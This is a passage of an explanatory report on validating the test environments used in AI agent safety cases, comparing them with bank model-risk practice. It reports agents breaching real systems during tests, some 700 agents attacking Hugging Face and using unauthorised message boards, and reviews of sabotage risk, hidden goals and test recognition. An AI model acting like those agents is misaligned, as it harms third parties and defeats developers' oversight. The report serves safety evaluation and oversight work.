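| Half | 5.25% | 9.5% |
| All | 10% | 0% |

If the simulators share half of their misses, adding more with the same flaw barely helps. With three simulators, there would be about 5.01 per cent of hazards that none of them catches, and with a hundred there would still be 5 per cent.

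The more errors two simulators share, the less they disagree, so the worst pair looks the most reassuring. Engineers who assume the errors are independent can badly underestimate how many hazards both simulators miss. For example, they might estimate the total number of hazards with a standard method for estimating an animal population from two rounds of trapping, which multiplies the two catches and divides by the number of animals caught twice. Suppose there are 2,000 hazards and each simulator misses 200, of which 105 are missed by both. Each simulator then finds 1,800 hazards, 1,705 of which the other also finds, so together they find 1,895. The method estimates a total of about 1,900 (1,800² ÷ 1,705), which suggests that about five hazards remain undetected, when in fact 105 do.

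Two simulators can make the same errors even when their builders have nothing in common, because some problems are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this mathematically in 1985. Suppose every simulator catches the easiest 80 per cent of hazards and has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing each of the rest. Each simulator misses 10 per cent of hazards overall, but any two will both miss 5 per cent on average (20% × 0.5 × 0.5), rather than the 1 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated (10% × 10%).

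John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in a well-known experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. In some cases different programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem.

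### A second smart-home simulator

Zhan and colleagues, who compared simulated lamps with real ones, also tested whether a second simulator would have helped. They took the scenarios behind 160 stored results from the real lamps and ran them in S5-HES, which was built by a different team than their main simulator, SimuHome. S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate the 40 scenarios that included checks after a twentieth of a second. The two simulators produced the same verdict on every scenario that both could evaluate.

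The table compares the false clearances from SimuHome alone with those that remain if both simulators have to pass a scenario.

| What counted as success | SimuHome alone | Both simulators |
|---|---|---|
| The camera saw the new state at the time of the check | 30 of 160 (18.75%) | 21 of 120 (17.5%) |
| The home software showed the new state at the time of the check | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 0 of 120 |
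| The lamp was in the right state once everything had settled | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

On camera, requiring the two models to agree lowered the false clearance risk by 1.25 percentage points, but it left a quarter of the scenarios without a verdict. The gain came entirely from leaving out the fastest checks, which failed more often. S5-HES passed all 21 of the other scenarios in which the real lamp failed.

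In the home software's record, all 20 failures were among the checks that the second simulator couldn't assess, so the fall from 12.5 per cent to zero is even easier to misread as a success for that simulator. Leaving those checks unassessed was still of some use, but the researchers could have learned about this limit from the simulator's specification without running it.

Two teams working independently can both overlook the time a real lamp takes to switch off. The test covered only two simulators and one home. If the 120 joint verdicts were independent, they would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. But even at that rate, a rival simulator would have revealed few of the 21 failures.

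### Language models tend to make the same mistakes

Many test environments for agents use one language model to play the customer, another to imitate the tools and a third to grade the result. One check is to repeat the test with another company's models, which can reveal an error only if those models don't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

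Later studies of AI judges found the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

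*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Whether judges came from the same company made little difference to how correlated their errors were. Leading systems from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading system and a much weaker open one was only 0.07, but weaker judges are wrong more often. Adding five of them to six leading judges doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often than the three-judge panel's (91.5 per cent against 93.3). On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better.

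Unanimity doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine systems from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Differences in how much people disagreed about the items explained only a small part of the shortfall, so the shared errors were more than the kind of shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. (People's disagreement may be a poor measure of what AI systems find hard.)

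Voting can give worse results than using the best single system. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 systems answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single system answered 90.5 per cent. At least one system was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but nobody could have identified the right answer from the votes alone.

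Simulated people share errors too. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with real ones. The best simulation scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable systems were not reliably more realistic. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a likely common cause in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. Developers train these systems to be helpful assistants, and the systems remain cooperative even when prompted to play a frustrated customer. Replacing one simulated customer with another would therefore often leave the bias in place.

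Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much simulator error can be found by comparing two or more simulators. Six AI systems answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results. About 58 per cent of the variance in their errors was common to all six, so disagreement among them can't reveal that part.

The six were more useful for comparing two countries than for estimating opinion in one. They disagreed more on a bad comparison than on a good one 87 per cent of the time, but more on a bad single-country estimate than on a good one only 71 per cent of the time. Much of the error they shared was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's.

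This suggests that a pair of simulators may be more useful for judging whether a new agent is safer than the old one than for judging whether either is safe enough. The comparison works only if the shared error affects both agents equally, which it might not if, for example, only the new agent recognises the simulator. Zerhoudi's evidence comes from surveys, and it is not yet known whether biases cancel in interactive tests.

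### Four laboratories and one contractor

The cybersecurity tests in which Claude accidentally reached the internet were part of a wider common-mode failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their agents had breached real systems during tests by the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular confirmed that the four disclosures concerned one issue.

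Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which an AI system helps a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. The engineers had checked that the company's name was not in use but missed a little-known website with that name. The scenario also had internet access by mistake, and agents from several laboratories attacked the real site.

Tests run by four laboratories are weaker evidence that such tests are safely contained if a single contractor set them all up. Suppose each laboratory had a 10 per cent chance of leaving a connection open. The chance that all four did so would be 0.01 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but 10 per cent if the contractor's mistake affected every test.

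Rerunning the scenario at another laboratory would also have been a poor way to find the fault. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so nearly every run would have looked normal.

Not all of that summer's incidents can be traced to the contractor. OpenAI (2026) states that the breach of Hugging Face was separate, and UK AISI ran its own tests. But a laboratory that wants a second opinion on a test environment should ask who built the first one. SR 26-2 tells banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. However, a bank usually can't tell whether its competitors have bought the same model, which is one reason supervisors compare banks.

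### What makes a challenger informative

Building the second model from different data is more promising than using a different builder or vendor. Knight and Leveson's programmers showed that a different builder is not enough, and a different vendor made little difference to Hossain and colleagues' judges. If the software company hires a second contractor to build another sandbox from the same repository, that sandbox will also lack the monthly invoicing job. If the contractor starts from the live database's access logs instead, the job will appear if it ran during the logged period. The company could also use a different method and have a program list every account that can read each table, which might reveal jobs that run too rarely to appear in the logs.

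The most valuable way for a second model to differ from the first is to draw on real outcomes, because these can expose an error that every model shares. Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven countries to estimate the simulators' shared bias on each question, then subtracted that bias from their estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction did not change how much the simulators disagreed, so comparing them with each other could not have revealed the bias.

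A developer can use past incidents to estimate how many errors two simulators share. Suppose the software company tries to reproduce 40 real failures in two sandboxes. Each sandbox misses four, and three of the four are the same. If the sandboxes' errors were independent, they would share at least three misses only about once in 630 attempts, so even a small set of incidents can rule out independence. The estimate of shared errors may still be too low, since the company can only test failures that somebody noticed.

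A second model is still useful when its errors are correlated with the first's. Many errors are slips in building a model, like the overseas office whose positions a bank recorded incorrectly, and a second team is unlikely to make the same slip. Another group of engineers setting up the same cybersecurity test might well have closed the internet connection. Even with half of the misses shared, a second simulator reduces undetected hazards from 10 per cent to 5.25 per cent. In a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's programs, a majority vote among three of them was still many times more reliable than a typical single program. A second simulator can be well worth its cost, as long as the safety case doesn't treat its agreement with the first as independent confirmation.

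How much credit agreement deserves depends on the shared errors. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their agent is unsafe, and that a simulator would miss the danger 10 per cent of the time. If the agent passes in one simulator, they can be about 91 per cent confident that it is safe (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). If it also passes in a second, their confidence should be:

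- 99 per cent if the simulators' misses are independent
- 95 per cent if half are shared
- 91 per cent if all are shared, so that the second pass adds nothing

Safety engineers call an argument with separate lines of evidence for the same claim "multi-legged". In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed one that combined statistical testing with a formal check that the software met its specification. These legs differ much more than two simulators do, but they can still share a weakness, such as a mistake in the specification. Littlewood and Wright also found that, under some assumptions, additional favourable evidence could lower confidence in the system. A very long run of tests without a failure may mean that the software is excellent, or that whatever checks the results is broken.

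The example suggests that the software company would gain more from a different kind of argument leg than from another sandbox. It could remove the agent's permission to delete tables and show from the database's access rules that the agent has no other way to delete them. That argument doesn't depend on the sandbox being complete. Both legs would still depend on the company's list of what counts as customer data. If the list omits some records, the agent could expose them while passing every test and obeying every access rule.

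## How independent must the people who check the environment model be?

The engineers who made the sandbox and the list of customer data know the system best, but if they also check their own work, they may overlook the same invoicing job twice, and they may want the agent to pass. Banks have the same problem with their financial models and address it through effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Regulators expected this of both JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, yet each adopted a model that hid a large risk. AI companies have begun to invite outside reviewers, who have improved the companies' published arguments but have had no power over releases.

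### What effective challenge requires

Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The 2011 guidance called these conditions competence, incentives and influence.

An error in the environment model survives if the reviewer misses it, keeps quiet about it or gets overruled, so independence matters at all three stages. Suppose a reviewer notices 80 per cent of serious errors, reports 80 per cent of those, and persuades managers to fix 80 per cent of the ones reported. Then only about half of the errors get fixed (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If managers fix only 20 per cent of reported errors, 80 per cent remain even when the reviewer notices and reports every one.

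Banks usually divide the work among three groups. Developers build and test the model, and validators look for its errors and limits. Internal auditors check that the validation was rigorous and that the bank followed its own policies, but they don't repeat the validation. At the software company, the engineers would build the sandbox and a second team would compare it with the live database's logs. An auditor would then check whether the company delayed the release when the second team found a missing job.

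US regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This is a smaller change than it seems, because in their 2011 guidance they already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, although they generally expected validators to have no stake in the result.

A good argument for this position is that a small company may employ only three people who understand its sandbox, and a reviewer from another department might approve whatever they wrote. But an outsider can find out who reports to whom much more easily than how hard a reviewer challenged the work.

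Standing may be the hardest condition to meet. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that banks often note warnings from their model-risk staff but rarely act urgently until a regulator steps in. At some banks, managers press the staff to revise an inconvenient result until it looks better. The article relies on anonymous interviews, so it can't establish how common these practices are. Interviewees repeatedly named JPMorgan as a bank that now takes the work seriously, though one of its offices did not in 2012.

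### The model that halved JPMorgan's risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. By early 2012, its London team had a huge position in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders nicknamed one member of the team the London Whale.

According to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit that January and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Managers temporarily raised the limits while they sought approval for a new model, which the bank adopted at the end of the month. For 27 January, the old model calculated a value-at-risk of $132 million and the new one $66 million. The change ended the breach without making the position any safer, and the traders increased the position, which eventually lost at least $6.2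 billion.

JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found an error in a spreadsheet used for the bank's value-at-risk model. The spreadsheet divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, but the modeller had intended to divide it by their average. Because the sum is twice the average, this probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The modeller had never built such a model before, and staff entered the data by hand.

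The bank did have a formally independent Model Review Group, whose members saw that the manual spreadsheets were a weakness. They approved the model before the office had fixed this, on the condition that it automate the process, which it never did. They also asked for only limited back-testing, and the investigators found some evidence that they had hurried because of pressure from the office.

A better review might not have prevented the loss. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers who ignored so many warnings might also have ignored a correct value-at-risk figure.

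### The assumption that removed a breach at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. One of its measures of this risk was the change in its economic value of equity, the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. This change depends on how long depositors will leave their money in the bank. A deposit that stays for years at a low rate becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, which offsets part of the loss on the bonds.

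A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, so its equity is $10 billion. A rise of two percentage points in interest rates would cut the value of its assets by $8 billion. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for an average of two years, their present value falls by about $3.6 billion (90 × 2% × 2), so equity falls by $4.4 billion, or 44 per cent. If it assumes three years, equity falls by only $2.6 billion, or 26 per cent. Changing the assumption from two years to three would therefore bring the bank within a 30 per cent limit on the fall in equity.

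The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of SVB's failure found that the bank had made a change of this kind in April 2022. After breaching its limit, the bank assumed deposits would stay longer, which removed the breach without reducing the risk. The reviewers considered the assumption poorly supported, partly because rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

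SVB had no working chief risk officer for much of 2022, so the person best placed to object was missing. Outside supervisors had the legal power to intervene, but they formally criticised the bank's interest-rate modelling only that November. The review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they found. (The Federal Reserve was judging its own supervision, although it used staff who had not supervised SVB.)

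Changing an assumption after a bad result is sometimes justified. If the software company's agent deletes a table in the sandbox, the engineers may object that the live system keeps a backup, and they may be right. The danger is that they look for such differences between the sandbox and the live system only when the agent fails. An independent checker would also look for tests the agent passed only because the sandbox had a backup that the live system lacks.

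### How much banks' own models understate risk

Two cases can't show how common the problem is, but economists have measured it across many banks. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied Germany, where banks began in 2007 to use their own estimates of default risk to calculate their capital requirements. Banks switched one loan portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old systems, including loans to the same company. Actual default rates under the new system were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated.

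The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. German supervisors had approved the models, so outside approval did not prevent the bias.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied American loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank estimated the chance that the same borrower would default, so differences between the estimates couldn't come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, the estimates differed by as much as 1 percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third.

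In a study of trading models, Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own value-at-risk figures more often in the next quarter. The effect was strongest when the financial system was under stress.

Plosser and Santos found that the same bank's estimates became more optimistic when its capital was lower. A permanent difference in skill between the modellers at weak and strong banks can't explain this. A developer that can't release an agent until it passes in a sandbox has a similar reason to be optimistic about the sandbox. We can't estimate from these studies how large the resulting bias would be.

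### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have no supervisor with a bank examiner's powers, but some let outsiders read their safety arguments before or soon after publication. The best-documented examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the AI system for reasoning openly about misbehaviour. Anthropic replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. To check for misstatements, METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but it managed only one interview before publication.

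Over several drafts, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic largely agreed with METR and with its own internal reviewers, though it didn't endorse every concern.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that the system couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. It expected AI systems to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, which is an objection to the environment model. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

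For this review, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The answers revealed problems that the published text did not. For example, Anthropic said its SHADE-Arena tests of hidden side tasks had methodological flaws and probably overstated Opus 4.6's skill. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that result but made METR more suspicious of the other experiments. METR also recommended increasing monitoring of Claude Code from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues.

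METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic systems posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

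The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as 16 who thought it was close to zero. Five employees at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them. METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. In an updated review, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

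These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find errors and get a document changed, but much weaker evidence that they can affect a release, since Opus 4.6 was already public when METR began its March review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but didn't, and its publication checks led to only one change, in which METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about training. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so others would probably have noticed if one had never appeared.

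METR wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive details. It came closer to that in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

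### Was the investigation at OpenAI independent?

The terms of a review were publicly disputed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their work as a third-party assessment and their report as independent. OpenAI had also brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check key findings of its own investigation.

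There is a fairly strong case that the work was independent. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The investigators read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They published embarrassing findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR considers the arrangement an excellent precedent.

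Critics replied that other industries wouldn't call such an investigation independent. OpenAI set the investigation's period, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators had agreed to answer only seven questions, which didn't cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR needs the company's goodwill to investigate the next incident.

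METR acknowledges some of this pressure. It says it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions on the seven questions.

The investigators seem to have been free to reach unwelcome conclusions but not to choose which questions to investigate. The questions left out matter most for a safety case, because a description of one attack doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop another.

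The investigators also couldn't run the research system behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt.

The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The investigators found that its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A reviewer with no financial ties to a developer can still depend on the developer's AI system to understand the evidence.

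### Who could do the checking

Few companies promised in writing to have outsiders validate their risk models, which describe how an AI system could lead to harm and so include assumptions about its surroundings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, including this kind of validation. Only Anthropic mentioned it, and only for the security of its systems against theft. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

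The ratings cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. The raters disclosed a conflict of interest. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The field has so few experts that reviewers often have some connection to the companies they assess.

The table compares the main kinds of checker, with bank supervisors included for comparison.

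| Checker | Access | Who pays | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal second team, such as Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team | Unredacted reports and direct contact with colleagues | The developer | Can object, but executives decide |
| Paid contractor, such as Irregular | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | None |
| Unpaid reviewer, such as METR | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Mainly donors, though developers may provide free computing | None |
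| Government institute, such as UK AISI | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | None |
| Licensed auditor, as some people propose for AI | A legal right, if the law grants one | The developer or a common fund | Could refuse a certificate, if the law requires one for release |
| Bank supervisor | A legal right to examine the bank | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | Can forbid a bank to use its own model for capital |

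An internal team is most likely to notice that the sandbox lacks a job, because it can search the live database. An outsider may not know what the live system contains. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, for example, had to reconstruct the deployment themselves. But the internal team may be under pressure to approve the sandbox if its managers have promised customers a release date. One solution is for an internal team to compare the sandbox with the live system while an outsider chooses some of the comparisons and checks the records.

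An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an outside checker. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some plants to a different system. A common fund paid their auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

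The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a sandbox. But the auditors had the same qualifications under both systems, so the old reports were wrong mainly because of incentives rather than a lack of skill.

A developer can also let a body within its own structure request an external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can do this for the company's risk reports. According to Zvi and The Next Web, it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

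### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes furthest in requiring independent checks. Developers of the most capable systems who sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those systems, in addition to running their own tests. Signing is voluntary, but it gives these developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

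A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when its system is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code also requires evaluation results to be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test environment, so an outside evaluator has grounds to question the sandbox as well as the score, but can't block a release.

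California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety policy that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report to what extent outside evaluators were involved with each new system. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A company that breaks its own policy can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published policies and incident reports.

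Some proposals would give outsiders a firmer role. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit over a limited period with limited access to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

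Some critics of the OpenAI investigation want the law to compel access, as it does for the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions. Aircraft makers can contribute their engineers' expertise but don't take part in the final analysis. The board can't ground an aircraft; that power belongs to a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. An AI investigator set up the same way could establish that a sandbox had been misleading, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to stop the release.

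## Which banking practices would strengthen an AI safety case?

AI developers could adopt most of the banks' practices now, without waiting for a law or a regulator. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve employees writing in a personal capacity, found that banks' governance practices carry over to AI agents almost intact, including inventories, separate reviewers and audit. They also found that agents have no equivalent of a bank's capital.

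They were writing about agents rather than test environments. A banking practice's value to a safety case depends on which kinds of environment-model error it addresses, whether the conditions it needs hold for agents, and what it costs. The five kinds are unrealistic responses, omissions, a wrong boundary, an agent that recognises the test, and changes after the test.

### Listing and rating the assumptions

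Banks keep an inventory of their models. A safety case needs an inventory of assumptions instead, each specific enough for an engineer to check, such as that the dummy payment service fails as often as the live one. The claim that the sandbox is realistic is too general to check.

The list helps most with wrong boundaries and later changes. For example, before the software company moves to a new cloud provider, its staff can look up every claim that depends on its current one. The list can't include omissions nobody has noticed. The people who run the live system could probably write a first version in a few days.

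Banks then rate their models by materiality. Nagaraj and Lee would rate an agent by its autonomy (how many steps it takes between human checks), how reversible its actions are, and how much it can reach. A developer can rate each assumption similarly, by asking what would happen if it were false. An error in the sandbox's date format would make a report look odd, whereas a false assumption about backups would permanently lose customers' data.

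This takes a few hours and doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. It finds no errors itself, and staff may give an assumption a low rating to avoid checking it.

### Limits on use and margins

A bank has to rely partly on its staff to use a model only as approved, but an AI developer can often enforce a limit in software by withholding permissions from the agent. If the coding agent can't delete, rename or alter a table, it can't break the missing invoicing job in any of those ways, even if nobody knows the job exists. The limit also holds if the agent behaves differently outside the test. It fails if the agent can get around its permissions, for instance because a copied file contains an administrator's password.

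General-purpose AI systems particularly need such limits because people can easily put them to unapproved uses. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the heightened risks for banks.

Limiting what the agent can do leaves some of its work to people. If the coding agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, 40 of them involve deleting a table, and a person needs 15 minutes for each deletion, the limit adds ten hours of human work a month. The same limit would make an agent useless if its whole job were clearing out old data.

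Margins work well for small, measured errors, such as a live service that responds more slowly than its copy. They don't work if an agent has no failures in the sandbox, because multiplying a measured failure rate of zero by the Basel minimum of 1.5 still gives zero. The developer should instead apply the margin to an upper bound on the failure rate, or build it into the system as extra time or a spending cap.

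For example, the company could hide a table for 100 days before erasing it. A monthly job that needs the table would fail during that time, and staff could restore the table. Nagaraj and Lee calculate recoverability as the chance of detecting a harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If staff notice 95 per cent of wrongly hidden tables in time and can restore 99 per cent of those, they recover about 94 per cent. A longer wait would raise the share noticed in time, but it would not help with leaked data, which nobody can take back.

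### Comparing forecasts with results

In outcomes analysis, the developer forecasts how often certain events will happen in live use and then counts them. It should commit to both the forecast and the counting rules before release. Otherwise, staff who see a bad result may find reasons to change the rules, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed its deposit assumption after breaching a limit.

Comparing live results with sandbox results can reveal that the sandbox responds unrealistically, that the agent recognizes it is being tested, or that the sandbox omits common situations, because each can make the results differ. The comparison requires complete logs and events frequent enough to count. Grading the live results takes the most work. OpenAI's study of four releases shows that a large developer can make this comparison for conversations.

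Monitoring is the main protection against later changes. The developer should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the claim, and who has the authority to do so. Some triggers can be events, such as a new cloud provider or a new version of the agent. Others can be counts. Suppose the company forecasts that access controls will block two forbidden actions per 1,000 live tasks. If such actions occur independently, a trigger set at five or at eight would work as follows:

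| Trigger, per 1,000 tasks | Chance of a false alarm if the forecast is right | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is three times the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 blocked actions | 5% | 71% |
| 8 blocked actions | 0.1% | 26% |

The lower trigger seems better here because a false alarm only means that people must approve the agent's changes for a few days while somebody investigates.

### Challengers and independent validation

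A second sandbox may cost nearly as much to build as the first, and it reveals omissions only if its builders start from different information. The company would usually do better to compare its existing sandbox with the live system's logs.

Independent validation can address all five kinds of error if the reviewers can see the live system and have the authority to delay a release. The review of DeepMind's safety case took a total of nearly 80 working days. At an illustrative $150 an hour, that would cost about $94,000, which is trivial for a leading AI developer but a lot for a small company.

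AI agents might eventually make validation cheaper. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, calculates how much staff time an agent would have to save a bank to cover its cost. If the agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 plus $100 per review, and staff cost $150 an hour, it would have to save about 67 hours per review over ten reviews, or 14 hours per review over 50. The paper doesn't yet include tests of any agent.

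Its account of its own mistakes is more useful for now. An early version of the test suite passed all 41 of its own checks even though the program meant to compare a candidate with a reference never ran the candidate. A sandbox could have the same fault, so validators should destroy a fake customer record on purpose and see whether the sandbox reports it. If it doesn't, the coding agent's 3,000 clean runs are not evidence of safety.

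| Practice | Errors it helps with | Do its preconditions hold for agents? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of assumptions | Wrong boundaries and later changes | Yes, if the people who run the live system help to write it | A few days, then upkeep |
| Rating by materiality | None directly, but it shows where to look hardest | Yes | A few hours |
| Limits on use | All except a wrong boundary | Yes, where software can enforce them | Work the agent can't do |
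| Outcomes analysis with frozen forecasts | Unrealistic responses, test recognition and common omissions | Only for frequent events | Grading live results |
| Monitoring with triggers | Later changes, and omissions once they cause trouble | Partly, since logs are often incomplete | Running monitors and handling false alarms |
| Margins | Small, measured errors | Partly, since many measured rates are zero | A slower or less useful agent |
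| Challenger | Building slips, and omissions if it uses different information | Partly, since rivals often share errors | Up to the price of a second sandbox |
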